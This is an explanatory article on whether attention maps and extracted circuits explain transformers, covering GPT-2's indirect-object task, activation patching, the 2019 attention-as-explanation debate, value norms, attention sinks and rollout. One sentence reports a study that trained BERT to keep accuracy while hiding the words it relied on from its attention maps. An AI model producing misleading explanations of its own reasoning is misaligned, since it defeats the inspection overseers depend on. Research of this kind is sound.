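# Can attention maps and extracted subnetworks explain what a transformer does?

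## What a transformer computes and what counts as explaining it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, these language models assign a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training sets a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers by which it multiplies its input, and no engineer chooses them individually. Someone with access to a model can therefore print every step of its arithmetic and still not know why it gave one word a higher probability than another.

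Researchers commonly turn that arithmetic into an explanation in two ways. They display the model's attention weights, usually as a heatmap over the input words, or they extract a circuit, a small set of the model's parts that seems to produce a given behaviour. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), attention maps became popular soon after the transformer was introduced in 2017, and researchers were criticizing them by 2019. The search for circuits began in image models and extended to language models a little later. Whether either method explains anything depends a good deal on what the model computes.

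### One prompt, from words to prediction

English speakers complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced this task as indirect object identification (IOI) and studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, performs it. The model appeals to researchers doing this kind of work largely because it is tiny compared with today's leading systems.

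The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Here there are 14, and each name is a single token. A learned table turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, its embedding, and the model adds a second vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence. From then on every position has its own running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this running vector, the residual stream, as a shared channel: no processing happens in it, but every layer takes its input from it and adds its result back. One layer does this:

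x_new = x_old + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP block)

The vector at the end is thus the original embedding plus everything that any layer has added along the way. (A rescaling step called layer normalisation comes before each block. It complicates the algebra slightly, and the formulas here leave it out.)

Only the attention heads carry information from one position to another. GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each layer, 144 in all, and the heads within a layer work in parallel. Write X for the matrix whose rows are the residual-stream vectors at all positions. A head multiplies X by three learned matrices to get queries, Q = XW_Q, keys, K = XW_K, and values, V = XW_V. It then computes

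A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = A V W_O

where d is the length of each query and key vector, 64 in GPT-2 small, and W_O is a fourth learned matrix.

At the last position, the final "to", the query encodes what kind of content the position should receive. The key at each position encodes what kind of content that position contains. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, which gives one score per position. GPT-type models block out later positions, so a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. The head divides the scores by √d to keep them from growing with the dimension of the vectors. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, and W_O converts the average into the vector that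 the head adds to the residual stream at "to".

Queries and keys settle where a head gathers from, while the values and W_O settle what it passes on. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two operations are separable. An attention map is a picture of A alone. Here is part of one for an imaginary head, with made-up numbers:

| Gathering position | "Mary" | first "John" | "store" | second "John" | all other positions |
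|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| second "John" | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| "gave" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| final "to" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Each row adds up to 1, and a heatmap would colour the 0.60 under "Mary" darkly. That figure is invented, but it is close to the average weight of 0.59 that Wang and colleagues measured on the correct name in a few late heads of GPT-2 small. The weight belongs to a position and not strictly to a word, so the heatmap alone doesn't show that the model answers "Mary" because this head attends to "Mary". *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook from the software library TransformerLens, warns that by the later layers the vector at a full stop may hold a summary of the sentence before it, and that a head attending there may be using the summary rather than the full stop itself.

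The layer's MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") comes after the heads and processes each position separately. Ignoring constant terms, it computes W_2 σ(W_1 x). The matrix W_1 expands the 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units, called neurons. The fixed nonlinear function σ acts on each neuron, and W_2 converts the result into a vector that is added to the residual stream. Roughly, heads move information between positions, and MLP blocks transform it or retrieve facts. Later models alter the details. In Llama 3, several heads share one set of keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3 sends each token through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks.

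Finally, the model multiplies the last position's vector by an unembedding matrix, W_U, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. On a prompt nearly identical to the IOI prompt, in which John hands over a bottle of milk, the logits computed with TransformerLens are 18.09 for "Mary" and 15.35 for "John". The logit difference, 2.74, makes "Mary" about fifteen times as probable as "John". Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

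Researchers like this measure because it isolates the choice between the two names. Anything that leads the model to expect a person's name here, rather than "the" or "them", should raise both logits about equally and so cancel out. Researchers can also split the logit difference into direct contributions from each component. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the final vector is a sum and W_U acts on it linearly, so each logit is a sum with one term for every head, every MLP block and the embedding. A head's direct contribution doesn't include any effect it has by influencing a later head.

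### Faithful and plausible

All of this arithmetic is visible, so an explanation has to do more than show it. It has to be much shorter than the computation and still describe it correctly. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince their readers, from faithful ones, which accurately represent how the model reached its output.

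To show how far a convincing explanation can differ from a true one, they invent a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions with them, even though none of the heatmaps contains anything true about how the model works. Mistaking a convincing explanation for a true one could do harm in court, where a judge might rely on a false account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

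Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore can't establish that it is faithful, because anyone who could tell by looking would already understand the model. Comparing the explanation with the correct answer to the task doesn't establish this either, because a faithful explanation must also account for the model's mistakes.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find inputs on which the two disagree. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. This seems right, though it means that whoever offers an explanation must say where it holds.

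### Observing and intervening

An attention map is an observation, made by running the model on a prompt and recording the attention weights. Such maps might show that a head puts most of its weight on "Mary" whenever the model answers "Mary". They cannot show that the answer would have changed if the head had done something else, since other heads might have supplied the name anyway. To find out, researchers have to intervene by changing the head's activation (the numbers it produces on a given prompt), running the rest of the model with that change, and comparing the outputs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the move from observing heads to intervening on them as the decisive shift in this line of research.

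The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a part's contribution by replacing its activation with something else. The choice of replacement can change the result.

Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, but 0 has no special meaning inside a network. Later parts may depend on a head's usual output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice. They used mean ablation, which replaces the part's activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever stays the same, so the choice of prompts matters. They used sentences built like the IOI sentences but with three unrelated names. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the task depends on.

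Resampling ablation replaces a part's activation with its activation on one other prompt, so the substitute is at least a value the part produces. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend taking substitutes from carefully chosen prompts. This lets the experimenter change one feature of the input while holding the others fixed, and it tends to keep the model closer to its normal operating conditions.

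### A worked patch

In activation patching, the general form of this swap, the experimenter copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs, which go as follows for the IOI sentence.

1. In the clean run the model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the experimenter saves its activations.
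2. In the corrupted run the second "John" becomes "Mary", so that the right answer is now "John". The experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run the model receives the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run.

The measure throughout is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which should be positive in the clean run and negative in the corrupted one. A normalised score then expresses how much of the gap the patch closes:

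score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. TransformerLens does this in GPT-2 small on eight prompts of the same type, where the average logit difference is +3.55 in the clean runs and −3.55 in the corrupted ones. The figures mirror each other because every prompt serves once as the clean version and once as the corrupted one. For example, a patch that raised the average from −3.55 to +1.42 would score 4.97 / 7.10, or 0.7.

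The notebook patches the whole residual stream at one position and one layer at a time. Patching at the second "John" restores nearly all of the clean behaviour in the early layers, while patching at the final "to" does so in the late layers. The switch happens at layers 7 and 8, counting from 0. Patching at other positions has essentially no effect.

Nanda, who works through the same case in *Attribution Patching*, points out that part of this result was inevitable. Before the first layer the two prompts differ only at the position of the second "John", and after the last layer only the final position feeds the prediction, so the information had to move from one to the other. The experiment shows that it moves directly, without stopping at the words in between, and within a narrow band of layers. The experiment cannot detect anything common to both prompts, such as whatever leads the model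 to expect a name. It also doesn't establish what the model does with the information. The model might detect the repetition at the second "John" and pass that fact on, or it might pass on the name itself and detect the repetition afterwards.

This patch put a clean activation into a corrupted run, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Resampling ablation does the reverse, putting a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two tests can give different results. Suppose that part C gives the right output only when parts A and B are both intact. Restoring A alone doesn't fix the output, because B is still corrupted, yet corrupting A alone breaks it. Now suppose that C needs only one of the two. Restoring either A or B fixes the output, and corrupting just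 one of them doesn't break it. A researcher who runs only one type of test can therefore miss parts that matter.

### The model as a graph

Patching parts one by one produces a list of parts, so to describe how they work together, researchers redraw the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as heads and MLP blocks, and each edge connects one component's output to another's input. The residual stream suits this description because the input to any component is a sum of earlier outputs, and each term in the sum can count as an edge. An experimenter can patch a single edge so that only one later component receives the altered value. Counted this way, GPT-2 small, with its 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, embedding and output, has 11,611 edges, and nearly three times as many if a head's query, key and value inputs count separately.

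Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph C of the full graph M that is responsible for some behaviour. They run C on its own by ablating every node of M outside C and taking the resulting logits. Their circuit for the IOI task includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Other researchers use finer nodes, such as directions in activation space. Some draw a graph for a single prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues drew one for a whole class of sentences. "Subnetwork" is a looser term for any chosen subset of a model's weights, neurons, components or connections, whether or not anyone has worked out what the pieces do.

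Each way of explaining a transformer rests on a claim that could be false. For attention maps, the claim is that the inputs with high attention are the ones that mattered to the output. Kadem and Zheng observe that people seldom stated this outright. It is still the reason the maps are interesting, and it can be tested. If the highlighted words mattered, erasing them should change the output, and erasing the others should change it little.

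Extracted circuits come with the stronger claim that a small subnetwork is the mechanism by which the model produces a behaviour. Running the subnetwork alone and getting the right answers does not establish this, since the intact model may also use other parts, or use them instead. According to Barez and colleagues, such work still has the limitation that an analysis can find a real causal pathway without establishing whether it is sufficient or only one of several that jointly produce the behaviour.

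## Do attention weights show which words mattered?

In 2019 researchers began testing in earnest whether high attention weights pick out the words that matter. They mostly tested recurrent networks, the type of language model that transformers were then replacing. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reported that high weights usually don't pick out these words. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that some of the tests proved much less than they seemed to.

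In the networks that Jain and Wallace studied, attention comes near the end. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector h_t, the hidden state, at each word. An attention module gives each hidden state a weight α_t. The network averages the hidden states using these weights, and a last layer turns the average into a prediction:

c = Σ α_t h_t

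prediction = σ(θ · c)

This network produces a single list of attention weights for each text, one per word, whereas GPT-2 small would produce 144 grids of them. The hidden state at each word also reflects the rest of the text, because the network has already processed all the text on both sides.

Jain and Wallace proposed that if attention weights are faithful, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both conditions on film reviews, news articles, tweets, hospital discharge summaries, question answering and judgments about whether one sentence follows from another.

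### Agreement with other measures

"Attention is not Explanation" compares attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how fast the prediction changes as the word's input changes slightly, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how far the prediction moves when the word is deleted. The paper compares the resulting word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated rankings about 0, and reversed rankings −1.

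These are their average correlations between attention and gradients, with one figure for each of the two classes in a task:

| Data | Task | BiLSTM | Averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | sentiment of a sentence from a film review | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB | sentiment of a whole film review | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | baseball or hockey | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 |
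| Diabetes | diagnosis from a discharge summary | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Anemia | acute or chronic, from a discharge summary | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 |

The averaging encoder processes each word separately, so the attention weight at a position applies only to the word there. Its much higher scores suggest, as Jain and Wallace suspected, that the problem lies less in attention than in the BiLSTM, which mixes information from different words before attention weighs them.

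One objection to Kendall's τ is that it counts every pair of words equally, even though most words in a long review hardly matter and their order near the bottom of each ranking is close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace conceded this but pointed out that the same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was higher by 0.2 or more on average. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) instead used the Pearson correlation, which depends mostly on the few words with large scores. For an ordinary LSTM, the paper reports correlations with gradients of 0.71 on SST, 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, where Kendall's τ had been near 0.1. People reading a heatmap look at the darkest words, so Pearson is probably closer to what they need. But the correlation was only 0.19 on recognising duplicate questions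 and 0.16 on a question-answering task that requires two supporting facts.

There is a worse problem with agreement as a test, which is that the other measures don't agree with one another either. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared attention with five established methods for scoring input words, on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. They left out comparisons between methods that are close relatives. Average values of τ were:

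| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| The other methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |

On the transformer, attention agreed with the established methods slightly better than those methods agreed with each other. A low correlation is evidence against attention only if the other ranking is known to be right, and here at most one of the rankings could be. Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging explanations by comparing their rankings. They also doubted that a single correct ranking exists, since several different rankings might each capture part of what a model does. In a longer version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), Neely, Schouten and colleagues recommended asking people whether an explanation fits their intuition. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility and faithfulness,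 that would measure plausibility, so it can't replace the test Neely and colleagues wanted researchers to abandon.

High agreement can be uninformative too. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out the gradient exactly for a classifier with one layer of transformer-style attention and a linear output layer W_ℓ. With a single head, the gradient of the output f with respect to the embedding of word t is

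∇f = α_t [ W_vᵀW_ℓᵀ + (1/√d) · W_ℓ(v_t − Σ α_s v_s) · W_kᵀq ]

where q is the query, v_t the word's value vector, and W_v and W_k the value and key matrices. The left-hand term in the brackets is the word's effect through its own value. The right-hand term is its effect on the attention weights. Since α_t multiplies both, a word with almost no attention has almost no gradient. If the weights stay fixed, as they did in Jain and Wallace's calculation, only the left-hand term remains. It is the same for every word, so ranking words by the size of the gradient simply reproduces the attention ranking. (Jain and Wallace also multiplied by the word's embedding, which loosens the match.) The agreement in very simple networks thus comes partly from the algebra.

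Lopardo and colleagues still preferred gradients and similar methods to attention. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a word supports a prediction or counts against it, and they don't reflect what the output layer does afterwards. The researchers warned that the formula may not hold for deeper models.

### Changing the weights

Jain and Wallace's other condition was that different weights should change the prediction. They kept each text's hidden states fixed, shuffled its attention weights among the words 100 times, and recorded the median change in output. On many texts the output hardly changed, including some where a single word had received most of the attention.

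They then searched for the weights that differed most from the original ones while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and can't exceed 0.69. They let the output change by at most 0.01 in text classification and 0.05 in question answering. In many cases they found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum.

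Jain and Wallace's best-known example is a hostile film review. The network gave it a score of 0.01, meaning clearly negative, with high attention on "waste". A different set of attention weights, concentrated on "was", also gave 0.01, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the score, so a heatmap highlighting either would be misleading.

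Mohankumar and colleagues found a reason for this insensitivity. When the hidden states are nearly alike, it doesn't matter much how the network averages them. In a three-word text, for example, the last layer might turn the hidden states, taken one at a time, into scores of 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would then give a total score of 2.0, and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 would give 1.93. If the scores were 4, 0 and −1, the same two sets of weights would give 3.1 and −0.4.

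Mohankumar and colleagues found that LSTM hidden states are alike. The average cosine similarity between a text's hidden states and their mean ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. When they trained LSTMs with a penalty on this similarity, it fell from 0.69 to 0.08 on IMDB, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights changed the output of the retrained networks a good deal more, and these networks put less weight on words that should not matter. In Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11% of the tokens and received 28.6% of the ordinary LSTM's attention, but only 3.1% of the retrained one's. So whether an attention map is faithful depends on the particular trained network, and training can partly fix an unfaithful one.

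In the film review example, Jain and Wallace moved weight between hidden states without changing the words. The hidden state at "was" may already record that the review contains "waste", so "waste" could be the decisive word under both sets of weights. The example shows that a high weight at a position is poor evidence that the word there mattered, but only changing the word itself could test whether "waste" was important.

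### Erasing what the weights point to

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They checked only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, leaving aside how each hidden state relates to its word. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's choice among five or ten categories changed.

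Erasing one item at a time gave mildly encouraging results. In networks whose final attention layer weighs whole sentences, erasing the sentence with the highest weight changed the output more than erasing a random one in the vast majority of cases. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither erasure changed the decision. Redundancy explains some of this, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to produce the same decision. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same difficulty with ablating one of two interchangeable parts.

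Serrano and Smith erased more and more hidden states, starting from the top of a ranking, until the network's decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. Sixteen of their networks had an encoder that mixes information between words or sentences. In ten of these, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on more than half of the test texts. In all sixteen, the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures outnumbered those on which the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Many decisions also didn't change until a large fraction of the hidden states had been erased, even in texts of several hundred words where a heatmap would have highlighted only a handful.

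The encoder again made a large difference. Networks that mix each word only with its near neighbours changed their decisions much sooner than recurrent networks did. In networks with no encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

Serrano and Smith's erasure result seems to be the strongest of the 2019 results against using attention to rank importance. It doesn't assume that gradients are correct, because finding a smaller set of hidden states that reverses the decision shows that the attention ranking missed it. But erasure also has weaknesses. *Learning to Explain* (2026), which trains a system to predict human judgments of word importance from attention patterns, points out that removing tokens creates inputs unlike those in training and that a model may compensate through other pathways. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights to limit the first problem, but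 rescaling cannot remove it.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing but objected to the experiments that altered the attention weights. A network learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else it learns, so weights that a researcher sets separately for each text may be ones the network would never produce. Jain and Wallace had not found a network that generates their alternative weights.

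Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only one. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the network reduces 179 weighted states to a single number. Many combinations of weights are bound to give the same number, but that doesn't make the network's own combination a false account of what it did. Jain and Wallace had allowed for both points when they listed the limits of their work, though they thought a model with several plausible explanations ought to highlight all of them.

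The point about uniqueness is sound if the question is how the network combined its hidden states on a given run. It helps less with the usual purpose of a heatmap, which is to show that one word mattered more than another. If swapping the two words' weights doesn't change the output, the difference between the weights is weak evidence for that claim.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on LSTMs with the same classification data. They scored most of the tests by F1, which combines the share of a network's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. A perfect F1 score is 1.

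They began by freezing all the attention weights at the same value, to see whether a network needed attention at all. F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, another news dataset, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped both datasets, reasoning that nobody should expect an explanation from a part the network can do without. Dropping 20 Newsgroups removes the most damaging row in the table of correlations above, where attention and gradients had agreed least.

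Next they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values, to find out how much attention weights vary by chance. On SST the weights were surprisingly stable. On Diabetes, for patients without the diagnosis, they differed widely from one network to the next. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace's adversarial search found for those patients look less remarkable, but it also means that two equally good networks can give a doctor different heatmaps for the same patient.

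For the third test they built a simple MLP network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and supplied it with fixed attention weights from elsewhere. If the LSTM's weights identify useful words, they should help the MLP too. The adversarial weights in this comparison came from the fourth test, in which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new LSTM to imitate the original's predictions while producing attention weights as different as possible. It minimised

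loss = TVD(new prediction, original prediction) − λ · KL(new weights ‖ original weights)

where TVD, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the predictions are, KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the weights are, and λ sets how much the difference in weights counts. Unlike the hand-set weights, these come from one network that has to produce them consistently for every text. The F1 scores were:

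| Data | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | MLP, equal weights | MLP, LSTM's learned weights | MLP, adversarial weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The learned weights beat equal weights on every dataset, and also beat weights that the MLP learned for itself, which scored 0.699 on Diabetes. So the learned weights contain information about which words are useful for the task, and a quite different network can use it. The adversarial weights performed much worse on three datasets. On Anemia they performed as well as the learned weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to skewed data and to a few telltale words that an adversary can hardly avoid. The adversarial weights also stayed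 closer to the original ones on that dataset.

The trained adversaries themselves did well, which is awkward for the defence of attention. On all four datasets Wiegreffe and Pinter found one whose weights differed from the original by more than 0.4 in Jensen–Shannon divergence and whose F1 roughly matched the original's. The IMDB adversary that supplied the weights in the table had a divergence of 0.615, near the maximum, and still scored 0.905. Its weights brought the MLP down to 0.700. Presumably it had moved the useful information into hidden states at other positions, where the LSTM could use it and a network that reads single words could not. Someone shown its heatmap would have learned little about which words it relied on. (The Diabetes comparison is less clean, because the adversary's own F1 had already dropped to 0.690.)

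Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how freely the weights can vary, since hand-set weights could differ more than trained ones for the same change in prediction. They also confirmed that alternative weights exist for some tasks, and said this should give pause to anyone hoping to find the one faithful explanation in an attention map. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace had shown that a BiLSTM's heatmap isn't enough to credit a word with the prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter that the weights still carry information about the task. A network's weights can point to words that are useful in general without showing which ones it used on a particular text, and the MLP test can't distinguish the two.

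A later study has the same limitation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) grouped hidden states by attention rank, with the top-weighted state from every text in one group, and estimated how much information each group carried about the output. With a BiLSTM and the additive form of attention that Jain and Wallace mainly used, higher-ranked groups consistently carried more information. The order became unreliable when the weights were nearly equal. Because the measure pools a whole dataset, it supports trusting the ranking on average but doesn't show whether any single heatmap is reliable. It also concerns hidden states, which in a BiLSTM are not the same as words.

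*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds both sides' concerns into its definition of faithfulness. An explanation's scores must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on the altered states those interventions create. Jain and Wallace's shuffled weights don't meet the second requirement, which is essentially Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint. The trained adversary avoids that complaint only because it is a different network, so its existence can't show what the original network relied on.

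### From a recurrent network to a transformer

Some of these findings depend on attention being a last averaging step. A BiLSTM has already carried information between words before its attention module does anything, which is why equal weights cost it so little. A transformer has only attention for that job. Neely and colleagues (in the 2021 paper) repeated the equal-weights test on both architectures, measuring accuracy:

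| Data | BiLSTM, learned | BiLSTM, equal | DistilBERT, learned | DistilBERT, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.667 | 0.659 | 0.779 | 0.599 |
| SNLI (the same question) | 0.807 | 0.804 | 0.871 | 0.770 |
| Quora (are two questions duplicates?) | 0.830 | 0.829 | 0.888 | 0.832 |
| IMDB | 0.872 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.879 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of a sentence) | 0.826 | 0.823 | 0.842 | 0.823 |

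DistilBERT clearly needs its attention weights to relate two texts, but needs them much less to classify the sentiment of one. The claim that attention is dispensable therefore doesn't carry over to DistilBERT. However, even when a transformer needs attention, its attention maps may not identify the important words. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained versions of the transformer BERT that kept their accuracy while giving almost no attention to words they relied on.

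The experiments that change attention weights also don't transfer directly to transformers. In a BiLSTM, a researcher can change the weights without changing any hidden state, because only the output layer comes afterwards. Changing one head's weights in an early layer of a transformer changes the residual stream, and therefore the queries, keys and attention weights of every later layer. A transformer also has no single list of weights to rank, so Neely and colleagues had to use a fixed rule to combine DistilBERT's layers into one score per word. Their low correlations may reflect that rule as well as the weights. Serrano and Smith warned that their test would be too coarse for language modelling, where almost any change might alter the top choice among tens of thousands of tokens. The logit difference avoids this problem by comparing two chosen answers.

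The mixing of words is still a problem in transformers. A transformer's later heads, like a BiLSTM's attention module, weigh positions that each combine information from several words, not the words themselves. Another standard caution about transformers is that their attention weights are not unique. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods for scoring inputs, gives this as a reason not to use a raw attention map as a measure of importance.

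How far an attention map can be trusted still seems to depend on how the model was trained, as it did for Mohankumar and colleagues' LSTMs. *CAMAL* (2026) trains the attention of image models with masks that mark the relevant parts of each picture. It reports that removing pixels in order of attention lowered these models' confidence faster than it lowered that of models trained with an earlier method of supervising attention, which suggests that the highlighted regions mattered more to the prediction. Language models seldom have such masks to train on, and an ordinary one learns its attention weights only to predict the next token.

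## What an attention map leaves out

An attention map shows which positions a head takes information from, but not what it copies from each one. It also omits what earlier layers have mixed into those positions, what the MLP blocks do, and why the head weighted the positions as it did. Much of the work since 2019 measures these missing parts or tries to include them in the analysis.

### The size of the value vectors

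Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position i as a sum over all the positions j that it gathers from:

output_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V) W_O

Here α_ij is the attention weight and b_V is a learned constant. The vector f(x_j) is what the head would add if it put all its weight on position j. If that vector is close to zero, position j contributes almost nothing, even with a weight near 1. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure the length of α_ij f(x_j) instead of α_ij alone.

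Suppose a head at the final "to" of the IOI sentence has these values (the numbers are invented):

| Position | Attention weight | Length of f(x) | Length of α f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When" | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| "Mary" | 0.20 | 6.0 | 1.20 |
| "store" | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

A heatmap would colour "When" darkly, though "Mary" contributes more than three times as much to the head's output. But the product measures only length, not direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and a long vector may not affect the choice between "Mary" and "John". Splitting the logit difference into direct contributions accounts for direction, but it no longer shows which tokens the head attended to.

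Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base, which has 144 heads, on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Within a head, the length of f(x) typically varied by about 22% around its mean, so for most tokens the attention weight alone is a tolerable guide to how much the token contributes to the head's output. In the most variable head, though, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The large discrepancies followed a pattern. Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator, a token that only marks where a passage ends, and that changing these weights made no difference to BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors are short where its weights are high. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The high weights and short vectors largely cancel, so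 the separator contributes little. This supports Clark and colleagues' guess that attending to the separator is a way of doing nothing. A head's weights must add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them short vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of f(x) but only 0.06 with the attention weight, so a heatmap of the weights would miss this effect. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched source words to their translations more accurately with the products of weights and vectors than with the weights alone.

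### Attention sinks

Many GPT-type models put a disproportionate share of their attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean. Xiao and colleagues named this the attention sink. Dangal and Shakya (2026) encountered it in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* while measuring how average attention falls with distance. In Llama 3.2 1B, a token 80 positions back received about a tenth of the attention that a token 5 positions back did. At 100 positions, the figure jumped to 3.7 times the level at 5, because a token that far back could be the first in the text. They had to exclude it from their analysis.

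When an attention map has a dark first column, the heads may be attending to the opening word because they have nothing to collect from the given input, not because the word matters to everything after it. Attention to BERT's separator token suggests this explanation. Whether it holds for a particular head depends on the length of the head's value vector at the first position, which the map doesn't show. Such attention sinks also distort any map that averages over heads, because heads that collect nothing count as much as the rest.

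### Words that have already mixed

To correct for the mixing of words before a late head gathers from them, Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). It multiplies the attention maps of successive layers:

Â_ℓ = 0.5 Ā_ℓ + 0.5 I

R = Â_L · … · Â_2 · Â_1

Ā_ℓ is the attention matrix of layer ℓ averaged over heads. The identity matrix I represents the residual stream, which carries each position's previous vector forward. R_ij estimates how much of input token j has reached position i by layer L.

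In the first layer of a hypothetical two-layer model, a full stop puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.2 on itself, while the last position attends only to itself. In the second layer's map, the last position puts 0.9 on the full stop, 0.1 on itself and nothing on "Mary". Rollout averages each layer's attention with the residual connection, so after the first layer it scores the full stop as 0.4 "Mary" and 0.6 itself. In the second layer, the last position takes 0.45 of that mixture, which gives it final scores of 0.18 for "Mary", 0.27 for the full stop and 0.55 for itself.

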